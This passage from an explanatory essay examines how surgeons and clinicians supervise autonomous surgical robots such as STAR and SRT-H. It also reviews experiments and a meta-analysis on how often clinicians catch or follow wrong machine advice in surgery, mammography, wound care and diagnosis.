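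The excimer laser, which reshapes the cornea to correct eyesight, gives the supervising surgeon the least time to react. Gumbs and colleagues describe how the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser then carries out the treatment as a programmed sequence under real-time supervision. Many of these lasers fire several hundred pulses a second. At 500 pulses a second, a surgeon who sees the eye drift and releases the pedal half a second later has let through 250 pulses. Engineers therefore use an eye tracker, which moves the beam with the eye and pauses the laser if the eye moves too far. The surgeon can still end the treatment if the patient panics or the tracker loses the eye, but she cannot judge individual pulses, so her main check is on the parameters she enters beforehand.

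Bainbridge recommended this solution for failures that take only seconds: the response is automatic, and the human check moves to an earlier stage. It works because the cornea is predictable once the tracker has compensated for movement. The same is true of bone, and of the tumours enclosed in the skull or spine that the radiosurgery robot CyberKnife treats without touching them. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, point out that a plan made before the operation does not work for soft tissue, which shifts and deforms while the robot works on it.

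### STAR: sewing the bowel of a live pig

Saeidi and colleagues built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, to join two ends of the small bowel by keyhole surgery. One robotic arm carries a motorised suturing tool and another the cameras. The team marked the corners of the tissue with dye that shows up in near-infrared light, so the robot could find them even through blood.

STAR and its operator take turns. The operator starts the planning, and STAR waits for the pause between two breaths, when the bowel is still. It then draws up two suture plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches in the corners, where leaks are more likely. It discards any plan in which the tool would collide with the tissue, and the operator picks from the remaining plans. STAR places a stitch, waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, pulls the stitch tight and takes a new image.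 If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm, STAR prompts the operator to start and approve a new plan. If a stitch misses or goes through only one of the two layers, the operator adjusts the position slightly and has STAR repeat the stitch.

Saeidi and colleagues report that STAR completed more than 83% of the suturing without such an adjustment, up from 57.8% with an earlier version that sewed bowel held outside the body. STAR did worse in later tests in live pigs, placing 66.28% of stitches correctly at the first attempt, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. At that rate, a join of 20 stitches would need about seven corrections. Surgeons also reposition their needles, and the team counted such corrections for every method it compared. On artificial bowel, STAR was more consistent and accurate than experts working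 by hand or with a da Vinci, and the team reports the same result in the pigs, which it followed for a week. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* stresses that the pig test was small and controlled, with only four animals.

The operator supervising STAR had to notice any stitch that went through only a single layer, because such a stitch can leak. The pace helped, since the robot stopped after every stitch and a missed one could be repeated. The display was less helpful. STAR planned from a three-dimensional model of the bowel, but the operator watched a flat image, because the light patterns that the camera projects to measure depth would have been confusing to look at. Saeidi and colleagues judged this sufficient for supervision. A flat view may be enough for spotting a missed stitch, but it would make misjudgments of tissue depth by the robot harder to detect.

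STAR's software also sometimes misdetected the pause between breaths. It correctly detected the start and end of the pause 91.52% of the time in tests on artificial tissue and 90% of the time on images from live pigs. An operator would have trouble catching such an error before the needle moved.

### SRT-H: clipping and cutting a gallbladder

SRT-H, the robot that worked on eight gallbladders without human intervention, doesn't need marked tissue or a plan prepared in advance. Kim and colleagues trained it on about 18,000 recorded demonstrations. Some of these began with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, and then showed the movements that corrected it.

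*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, explains that the system's upper level processes the five most recent camera frames every three seconds. It then produces an instruction for the next task, a possible correction, and a flag that determines which of the two to use. The lower level turns the chosen instruction into about two seconds of movement. The upper level chose the right next task 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time. It chose the right correction from 18 options only 70% of the time, though it can choose again three seconds later.

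Many of the 17 tasks are repeats. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which published the training data, lists them. The robot grasps the gallbladder once, places three clips on each of two tubes and cuts each tube once. After each clip and each cut it returns to its starting position, which accounts for the other eight tasks. All 17 still have to succeed, and a robot that got each task right 99% of the time would complete them all in only about 84% of operations.

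SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In one of the corrections Kim and colleagues show on video, the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once before the upper level redirects it to a single tube. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved less and more smoothly but took nearly 41% longer. For this test, the team altered the robot's instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without damaging the tissue, so the surgeon could use the same specimens.

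"Without human intervention" means that nobody corrected the robot's surgical movements. People still loaded each clip and swapped the clip applier for the scissors, jobs a nurse normally does. ZME Science's headline is wrong in two ways, because the robot had this help and performed only one phase of the operation.

People had also done the part that demands the most judgement. Before removing a gallbladder, a surgeon has to clear away fat and connective tissue until she can see exactly two tubes entering the organ. The great danger at this stage is mistaking the main bile duct for the small one she means to cut. In the training specimens, people did this dissection before the clipping began. Hansen and colleagues also left out about 10% of the specimens because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. The remaining tasks refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube", so the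 robot had to find two visible tubes but not work out what they were. For the recordings, the team also held the organ upright with a third arm, kept the camera still and clamped the end of the duct to stop bile leaking.

The robot coped with eight organs it had never seen and with red dye that made the tissue look bloody. The tests did not include breathing or continuous bleeding, so they support a narrower claim than the one made by Axel Krieger, who led the work. He compared it to teaching a robot to "navigate any road, in any condition", as Healthcare in Europe reported in *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*.

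The robot's ability to correct itself poses a problem for its future supervisors. Suppose a surgeon sees the clip applier heading for both tubes. If she steps in, she may be interrupting a robot that was about to correct itself, which is a wrongful override, though a minor one. If she waits through six such moments in every procedure, she learns over many operations that the robot usually recovers, and she becomes slower to act when it doesn't. Kim and colleagues want people to be able to intervene easily by speaking to the robot, but the surgeon would still have to judge when to intervene.

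### Live animals in Hong Kong and Seoul

Reports of autonomous surgery on animals in China have multiplied since 2025, and many are hard to trace to a published experiment. One traceable example is the work of Long and colleagues in Hong Kong, who trained a robot in simulation and then tried it on a live animal. Yee and colleagues describe the three tasks as pulling tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing a clip, which are an assistant's jobs. The robot did not use electrosurgery, in which surgeons cut tissue and seal vessels with electric current, so its errors were less likely to do serious harm.

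Yee and colleagues in Seoul attached small sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded a surgeon removing the appendix from four live rabbits, and trained a robot on 849 of the recordings. The robot then operated on four other live rabbits with electrosurgery switched on and completed the appendectomy in three.

The Seoul paper does not claim full autonomy, and it describes the human role unusually precisely. The researchers divided the procedure into four phases: approaching and grasping the appendix, lifting it, moving the second instrument into place, and cutting. Software was supposed to recognise the current phase from the video, but it failed with the endoscope used in the live animals, so the surgeon indicated the phase by pressing a key. SRT-H's planner did a comparable job well on organs outside the body. The two systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but the Seoul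 result shows how a change of camera can require the surgeon to take over a task meant for software.

The robot could cut with current only if five conditions were met: its request was strong enough, the request came twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and an interlock under the operator's control allowed the current. The interlock lets a person veto the most dangerous action before it happens, which is much easier than using a stop button. The robot's controller allowed speeds of up to 50 mm a second, so an instrument could travel 10 cm during a two-second takeover, several times the width of anything the surgeon might want to protect. The interlock doesn't depend on her reaction time in the same way, but it can't prevent an instrument from tearing tissue without current.

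### Cataract surgery in people

In October 2025 Horizon Surgical Systems announced that surgeons had used its robot, Polaris, in cataract operations on ten patients, the first robot-assisted cataract operations in the world. In cataract surgery, a surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* names two operating surgeons, Uday Devgan and David Lozano Giral, and reports no adverse events.

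In *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, Krader reports that Devgan controlled the robot throughout five of the ten operations. The other five combined surgeon control with surgeon supervision. ESCRS's *The robotic revolution in cataract surgery* explains that Polaris builds a picture of the eye as it goes and proposes a path for the instrument, which the surgeon validates before the robot follows it. The surgeon can therefore catch an error when she checks the path or while the instrument moves along it. The back of the lens capsule, which she must not tear, is only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, so she may have very little time to catch an error once the instrument is moving.

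Krader does not say which steps the robot carried out under supervision, or how often Devgan took back control. Without those facts, the five mixed operations show that a surgeon and a robot can safely share a cataract operation at least a few times, but they give little evidence of how good the robot was or how much its supervisor contributed. By June 2026 Horizon had added a second arm that works inside the eye, made the machine smaller and improved the software that identifies tissue, but these changes came without new results in patients. In a November 2025 CataractCoach post, *World’s First Robotic Cataract Surgery*, Devgan reminded colleagues that Polaris was an investigational device without FDA approval.

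His forecasts go well beyond this evidence. He told Krader he was "100% certain" that during his career he would see an autonomous robot outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons. He also expects a surgeon to supervise every operation, from a few feet or a few thousand miles away. The distance matters because a surgeon in the room can pick up an instrument when the robot stops, while one on another continent can only stop the robot and hope that someone beside the patient can finish.

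Stroke treatment would make this problem worse. ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, made awards in August 2026 for autonomous stroke surgery and for surgery by microrobots. In many strokes, a specialist can remove the clot with a catheter threaded through the arteries, but brain tissue dies by the minute and many hospitals have no such specialist. An autonomous robot would be most valuable in those hospitals, where nobody on site could take over from it.

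Some stories claim that robots have already operated on people entirely by themselves. These stories usually don't name a hospital or surgeon or cite a paper, and there is no reason to believe them. Others report a real event under a misleading headline. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) is about teleoperation, and the line under its headline says that skilled surgeons controlled the robots' movements remotely.

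### Less work for the surgeon, or harder work

Saeidi and colleagues argue that more autonomy reduces the operator's workload and involvement, so she can concentrate on keeping the operation safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* makes a similar case for robots that steer the camera, which relieve the surgeon of a routine burden without displacing her judgement. Lee and colleagues are more doubtful. They think growing autonomy complicates the roles of surgeons and manufacturers, and ask what new technical skills surgeons would need. With current Level 2 and 3 robots, the surgeon controls risk by reviewing and deciding what the machine should do, but Lee and colleagues warn that this may not be enough for more autonomous robots.

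With the earlier version of STAR, the operator had to monitor every sub-step of every stitch. With the later version she intervened less often, which reduced her workload, but she was left to decide whether a plan suited the particular piece of bowel, whether the tissue had shifted enough to need a new plan, and whether a stitch had caught both layers. Those decisions take more surgical knowledge than adjusting a needle.

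A robot that works alongside a surgeon could give her more to watch, because until she can rely on it, she will have to monitor it while she does her own work. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates robot assistants that learn from examples to handle the thread while a surgeon sews, and concludes that this kind of help is feasible. A fair test would compare the robot with the assistants it might replace. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* makes this comparison on artificial organs, with the same surgeon working beside the robot and beside human assistants at three skill levels.

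Autonomy therefore seems to reduce the surgeon's work faster than it reduces the skill the work requires. A hospital that counts only her hand movements or her minutes at the console would see the reduction in work but could miss the new demands on her judgement.

### What a successful demonstration leaves untested

The most obvious limit is the small number of operations. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so SRT-H's eight successes don't rule out a failure rate nearly that high. By the same calculation, ten cataract operations without an adverse event are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Serious surgical complications are much rarer than that. A team would need about 900 operations in a row without a complication to show, with the same confidence, that it happens less than once in 300. These figures also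 assume that later patients resemble the earlier ones, but the first patients in a trial are seldom difficult cases.

None of these robots has had to show that it can handle a bleeding patient. When an artery opens, blood blocks the camera's view within seconds, and the surgeon has to find the source, press on it and decide whether to continue. Dye on a gallbladder outside the body changes the colours in the image but leaves the anatomy visible. Healthy pigs and rabbits also lack the scarring and inflammation that make human operations difficult. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* predicts that breathing, shifting organs and the nearness of the great vessels will further delay autonomy in chest surgery.

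SRT-H's supervisors had nothing to correct, so the trial can't be used to estimate s, the share of a machine's errors that an overseer catches. STAR missed about a third of its first attempts in live pigs, so its operator got regular practice at finding errors. If a later version misses one stitch in 500, its operator will find errors much harder to catch, and the 2022 results will not predict how well she catches them.

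The people who supervised these robots also differed from those who would supervise them in a hospital. Many had helped build the machine or had trained for the trial, knew its weaknesses, and were watching something new with their own reputations at stake. A surgeon overseeing her fourth gallbladder removal of the day, on a robot that has not failed for a year, has far less to keep her alert. To test whether she would notice the robot clipping the wrong tube, researchers would have to let it make that mistake, on a model or in a simulator, without warning her.

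## Experiments in which clinicians are given wrong machine advice

A simpler experiment is to plant the mistake in a machine's advice instead of its movements. Because the researchers know which advice is wrong, they can measure how often clinicians catch wrong advice (the rate s in the break-even condition) and how often they reject good advice (the rate f).

Morais, Filicori and colleagues asked 19 surgeons to judge suggested incision lines laid over 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. The lines imitated the output of an AI system, but no real system had produced them. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of the team's paper in *Surgical Endoscopy*, reports that the surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 incorrect suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

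These overseers caught 39.4% of the errors and wrongly overrode 23.1% of the correct outputs. Suppose a surgeon had the same rates and always cut in the right place after rejecting a wrong line. If every wrongful override did harm, she would improve only on a machine that was wrong in more than about 37% of cases, and few hospitals would buy such a machine. If only one wrongful override in ten did harm, the break-even point would fall to about 5.5%. The one-in-ten assumption seems closer to surgical practice, since a surgeon who rejects a good line usually picks another, and there is often more than one safe place to cut.

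The surgeons judged the suggested lines correctly 65.4% of the time. Together with the acceptance rates, this implies that there were about 160 correct lines alongside the 71 wrong ones. A surgeon who accepted every line would therefore have been right about 69% of the time, more often than the group, which rejected 28 wrong lines but also 37 correct ones.

It is less clear that automation bias caused this. The surgeons rejected nearly a quarter of the machine's correct suggestions, so they were hardly deferring to it blindly. Their larger problem was that they could barely tell good lines from bad ones. Someone who cannot judge an incision from a frozen image would produce similar rates without any bias. Urging these surgeons to be more sceptical would mostly make them reject more lines, both good and bad.

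A still frame also lacks much of what a surgeon uses to decide where to cut. She cannot move the camera, pull on the tissue to see where it gives, or remember what she dissected a minute earlier. With those cues she might have caught more of the bad lines. But she was not tired or dealing with bleeding, and the imitation system had no long record of success to make her less watchful. STITCHES therefore cautions that the experiment cannot show how real systems will perform during operations.

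In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons chose incision lines for stomach operations with and without software that identifies anatomy, and three experts scored the lines from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal). With the software, the odds of an unsafe line fell to a quarter of what they were without it, and the average score rose by 0.64 points. This benefit is compatible with the findings of Morais and colleagues, because the stomach study measured the average effect of software at its actual accuracy, whereas they isolated the effect of wrong suggestions. The software also gave a different kind of help, pointing out anatomy but leaving surgeons to choose the line, so they still had to think about where to cut.

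### What frozen frames leave out: the takeover

These surgeons judged still frames and did not have to stop a machine. A robot following the wrong line would keep moving while the surgeon thought.

To study takeover from a semi-autonomous robot, researchers have to record both the takeover time and how many failures the surgeon never notices. Either number alone can mislead. An average takeover time, for example, includes only the failures that people noticed, so a group that missed half the robot's failures and reacted to the rest in one second would have a better average than a group that caught every failure in two seconds.

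Catching errors late lowers c, the share of caught errors that the overseer corrects. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the surgeons' correct rejections had come after the robot had cut. If one wrongful override in ten did harm, the break-even error rate would rise from about 5.5% to about 10.5%. A surgeon who does badly with frozen frames would probably do worse with a moving robot, unless the movement revealed mistakes that don't show in a still frame.

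### Radiologists and mammograms

Radiologists grade how suspicious a mammogram looks on a standard scale called BI-RADS, and the grade determines what happens to the patient next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The suggested grade was correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which were the training set, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

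| Radiologists' experience | Right grade when the suggestion was right | Right grade when the suggestion was wrong | Machine error rate at which they break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The last column shows the break-even condition applied to the group averages, with every wrong grade counted as equally serious. The supposed AI was wrong in 30% of the 40 cases. Only the very experienced radiologists did slightly better, with about 29 wrong grades per 100 mammograms. The inexperienced ones had about 38.

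Some of these wrong grades would not have mattered to a patient, because a mammogram with nothing to see and one with an obviously harmless finding get different grades but both lead back to routine screening. A more serious weakness is that nobody read the mammograms without AI, which the team acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions happened to be harder, the radiologists would have misgraded some of them anyway. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a 60-point drop among the inexperienced radiologists, but without a baseline the study cannot show how much of the drop the wrong suggestions caused.

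In July 2026, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published a pilot study that compared readers' performance with and without machine advice. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers first interpreted the mammograms unaided, as a baseline, and six weeks later read them again with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions. The tool made the errors itself, but the researchers' choice of cases made them far more common than in ordinary screening. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 false alarms.

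Reading alone, the typical reader found 71% of the cancers that the tool missed, but this fell to 39% when readers could see that the tool had marked nothing. These were exactly the cases in which a human check could add something, and nearly half of that benefit was lost.

The false alarms gave the opposite result. Readers correctly dismissed 39% of those cases with the tool but only 21% when working alone, although one might expect a false mark to make a reader more suspicious. Readers working alone therefore misjudged most of the images that the software got wrong, which supports the theoretical premise that people share many of a machine's errors.

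Readers may have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms with the tool because they demanded stronger evidence before recalling any patient. Eye-tracking cameras also showed that, on the cancers the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second, about 6% fewer than the 0.47 they made without it, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. These differences seem too small to explain by themselves why detection fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer, were unsure, and decided against recall because the tool had not marked it.

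Chen and colleagues recommend that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. A tool that marks more regions would miss fewer cancers, but it would slow readers down. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

### Wounds, written cases and language models

Outside radiology, the largest of these experiments involved 223 physicians and nurses. Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, asked them to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated, meaning softened and damaged by moisture. Participants first assessed images without help, as a baseline, and then made 1,338 decisions with recommendations, some of them wrong, from an image-recognition model.

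The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher with a correct recommendation than with an incorrect one. Kücking and colleagues describe this as being ten times more likely to decide correctly, but odds are not probabilities. Someone who is right half the time after wrong advice has odds of 1 to 1, and ten times those odds is 10 to 1, or 91%. Longer work experience would raise that person from 50% to about 65%, and strong performance in the unaided round would raise them to about 71%. Whether the recommendation was correct therefore affected the decision more than any personal characteristic the researchers measured.

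Overall, the AI did not clearly improve or worsen performance compared with the unaided round, because the benefit of correct recommendations and the harm of incorrect ones roughly cancelled out. A different mix of the two would have changed the overall result. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier report on the wound images, Kücking notes that participants knew they would receive recommendations but not that these could be wrong. Introducing software this way in a hospital would encourage overreliance, so the result may reflect the instructions as much as the clinicians.

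Warning people does not remove the problem, however. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

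Three physicians scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the harm was confined to those three, the average loss on them was about twice as large, or 28 points for the overall score. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so the loss among those who read a flawed recommendation was probably even greater.

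The trial had no group working without the model and no group of untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the model did more harm than good or whether the 20 hours of training helped. It does show that trained physicians who were free to ignore the advice still followed some of the errors. The model's fluent explanations may be part of the reason. Unlike a wrong line on an image, a language model's wrong advice comes with an argument, and the physician has to find the flaw in it.

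Cardiac surgeons seem to have had trouble recognizing wrong answers from language models, although the evidence is indirect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which Leon and colleagues had surgeons rate the answers of five models to 15 complex cases. After seeing expert answers, the surgeons changed from approval to disapproval in 7.57% of ratings and from disapproval to approval in 2.59%. Leon and colleagues concluded that the surgeons had been too ready to accept plausible but incorrect reasoning. That is a reasonable reading, but the surgeons may also have been deferring to the experts.

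### Live patients and a machine that depends on its operator

The experiments described so far used stored images or written cases. Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, worked with live patients in Copenhagen and did not plant errors in the machine's advice. Twenty operators took turns scanning five patients, each with a thyroid lump, at five ultrasound machines. Eight were final-year medical students, three were junior doctors in ear, nose and throat surgery, and nine were senior trainees who used ultrasound every week.

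At each station the operator had ten minutes to scan the lump and grade it for risk. She then froze the best image and ran S-Detect, a program built into the machine that labels a lump as possibly benign or possibly malignant. After seeing the label, she graded the lump again. Edström and colleagues used the grade and the size of the lump to determine whether each operator was in effect recommending a biopsy, and compared this with the consensus of three experts.

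S-Detect was right 71.3% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who was using it, with the same patients and machines. It classified the only cancer correctly in just 15% of scans. Because the program analyses whichever image the operator freezes, she partly determines the error rate of the machine she is supposed to check. In the break-even condition, the machine's error rate and the overseer's skill are separate quantities, but here they are not fully separate. An operator who captures a misleading image may be misled by it herself and then get a second opinion based on the same image. Skill with the probe did not clearly protect against this, since S-Detect was right 74.4% of the time for students and 72.2% for senior trainees.

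In 90 usable comparisons, operators changed their biopsy recommendation only 11 times after seeing S-Detect's advice, seven times for the worse and four for the better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time, so the result is no evidence that S-Detect did harm. Overall accuracy was just under 70% both before and after the advice.

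These operators were much harder to sway than the radiologists Dratsch and colleagues tested. The operators had already written down their own grades, which may have made them reluctant to change them. The measure was also coarser, since an operator could change a grade without crossing the biopsy threshold.

S-Detect classifies lumps as benign or malignant, but the operators had to decide whether a patient needed a biopsy. The experts recommended a biopsy for four of the five patients, though only one had cancer, because biopsies are meant to settle cases that ultrasound cannot. A correct result of "possibly benign" could therefore lead an operator to skip a biopsy that the patient should have. Four of the 11 changes concerned a woman whose lump was benign but, in the experts' view, needed a biopsy. S-Detect classified it correctly in 90% of her scans. An overseer who knows how accurate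 a program is may still misuse it if she does not know what that accuracy measures.

### Why experience protects only partly

Dratsch and colleagues found that when a supposed AI suggested the wrong grade, very experienced radiologists chose the right one more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more often than right. The very experienced group was also less influenced by suggestions that were too high. The average bias in those cases was 4.0 among the inexperienced, 2.4 among the moderately experienced and 1.2 among the very experienced.

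Experience teaches a radiologist what cancer looks like, but not which cancers a new program tends to miss. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that the mental shortcuts experts rely on to work quickly can lead surgeons to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. A confident suggestion that fits a familiar pattern gives an expert a reason to stop looking, and stopping early is usually efficient because the first impression is usually right.

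Experts can also resist bad advice by ignoring all advice. In the ultrasound experiment, senior trainees accounted for only one of the 11 changed recommendations and students for seven. But the trainees' first recommendations agreed with the experts 68.9% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the students, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who ignores all of the machine's advice avoids its errors but also misses its good advice, and we can't tell from her unchanged recommendations whether she can distinguish the two.

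Machine assistance may even hinder experts. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* tested whether surgeons watching videos of real operations noticed injuries more often when software highlighted the anatomy. Surgeons without an advanced skills certificate did better with the highlighting, but certified surgeons recognised 70.4% of injuries with it and 84.6% without. This difference came from an exploratory analysis and was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that overlays can disrupt an expert's habits of visual search, but describes this explanation as speculative.

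Distrusting AI did not help either, at least in the wound experiment, where participants' trust in AI had no significant effect on their accuracy. A clinician can sincerely say she distrusts a program and still accept its advice about a particular image.

The value of experience is also harder to see when the machine is accurate. When the suggested grade was right, the accuracy of the most and least experienced radiologists differed by less than three percentage points. If the same response rates held with a machine that was wrong 2% of the time, the inexperienced would grade 78.5% of cases correctly and the very experienced 81.6%. If the machine were wrong 30% of the time, the gap would be more than nine points. A department that monitored only final accuracy could replace its senior readers with junior ones and see little change until the machine began to fail more often.

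### Whether planted errors exaggerate the problem

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than it should be in a hospital, because with a lower error rate researchers would need far more cases to observe enough errors. Wrong advice made up about 31% of the incision lines, 30% of the suggested grades in the main mammogram set and half of the recommendations available to Qazi's treatment group. In the Nottingham study, the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases.

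This inflates the total harm. If inexperienced radiologists fail to correct 80% of a machine's errors, a machine that is wrong 30% of the time leaves 240 uncorrected errors per 1,000 mammograms, but one that is wrong 2% of the time leaves 16. Experiments without an unaided group also leave out the benefit of correct advice. Suppose that software misses 10% of cancers and that readers' detection of those falls from 71% to 39%, as in Nottingham. The loss is about three cancers in every 100. The software would offset this loss if it raised detection of the other 90 by about 3.6 percentage points. The experiments are therefore consistent with a large Swedish screening trial in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

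The experiments may underestimate the share of machine errors that clinicians let through in practice. A participant who has just seen several absurd suggestions has much more reason to inspect the next one than a radiologist whose software has been right all week. Signal detection theory predicts that even a fully alert overseer will let a larger share of errors through as errors become rarer. If a machine were wrong 2% of the time and all mistakes counted equally, people who distinguish good advice from bad as poorly as the surgeons in the incision experiment would make the fewest mistakes by never overriding it. A surgeon who thinks a bad cut is far worse than a needless pause should still object sometimes.

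Other features of the experiments tend to make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice than they would be in daily practice. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study encouraged radiologists to trust a system they knew nothing about, and participants in the wound study had no warning that their system could fail. In daily practice, clinicians can learn what mistakes a program tends to make, ask a colleague, look up earlier scans or examine the patient again. They also know that a mistake could hurt a patient. But they can learn a program's typical mistakes only if they find out when it was wrong, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for a year or more.

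It also matters how obvious the errors are. An experimenter can attach a wrong answer to a clear image, where an attentive expert would have a good chance of catching it. Real software often, but not always, fails on images that experts also find hard. The Nottingham tool missed cancers that most readers could find without help, and raised false alarms on images that most of them also misread.

Sánchez classes findings from simulated reading experiments as signals, which suggest hypotheses but do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That is fair for any single percentage reported above, but the direction of the effect is better supported. Decisions were worse when the advice was wrong in studies of mammography, wound care and written diagnosis, which used different machines and different kinds of error. The main exception is the ultrasound experiment, which was also the one in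 which operators recorded their own opinion immediately before seeing the machine's advice.

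## Comparisons of the machine alone, the clinician alone and the two together

Experiments with planted errors measure how often clinicians catch wrong advice, but a hospital deciding whether to keep an overseer needs to compare overall results with and without one. For that, researchers have to test the machine alone, the clinician alone and the two together on the same task. Many don't test the machine alone, so they can report that clinicians did better with its help, but not whether the machine would have done even better without them.

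### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that reported results for the machine alone, the person alone and the two together. They searched for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments. Some participants were doctors, and others were students or paid online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, much as a radiologist does.

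Because the experiments used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. A negative g in the table means the person and machine together did worse than the baseline.

| The pair compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
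|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The person alone, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The machine alone, where the machine was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Where the machine alone did better than the person alone, people with the final say made its results worse on average, so they were not an effective check. A hospital could easily miss this loss if it compared only its clinicians with and without the software. In those same experiments, the pair outperformed the unaided person by 0.74, a larger gain than in the experiments overall, so the hospital would see a large improvement in the same tasks where its clinicians were making the machine's results worse.

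Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which a program was right 73% of the time on several tasks. Participants working alone judged hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 55% accuracy, little better than guessing. With the program they reached 69%, below the program's own score. On bird pictures they scored 81% alone and 90% with the program.

The program's error rate was 27% on both tasks, so the difference came from the people. To do better than the program alone, they had to correct its errors at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they overturned its right answers. Participants did not manage this on the hotel reviews, but on the birds they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, Bainbridge's objection holds for many of these tasks, because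 someone whom the machine outperforms is poorly equipped to decide which of its outputs to accept.

Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages cannot predict the result in a particular hospital. Part of the loss may also be a statistical artefact, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared each pair with whichever partner had scored higher, and the higher of two measured scores is usually partly due to luck. But they used the same baseline for both groups of experiments, so it is unlikely to explain why one group gained and the other lost. Neither explaining the machine's output nor stating its confidence made a significant difference.

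Many of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may still be worth keeping if she prevents rare but very serious errors. For example, an overseer might add needless pauses but stop the robot from cutting the wrong duct. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance, as when a surgeon dissects the tissue and a robot places the clips. The average result of those three was slightly positive, but too uncertain to rule out a loss.

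### Language models and written cases

The best-known comparison since then involved GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 26 of the 50 physicians were attending physicians and 24 were residents, who are still in specialist training.

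Physicians' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

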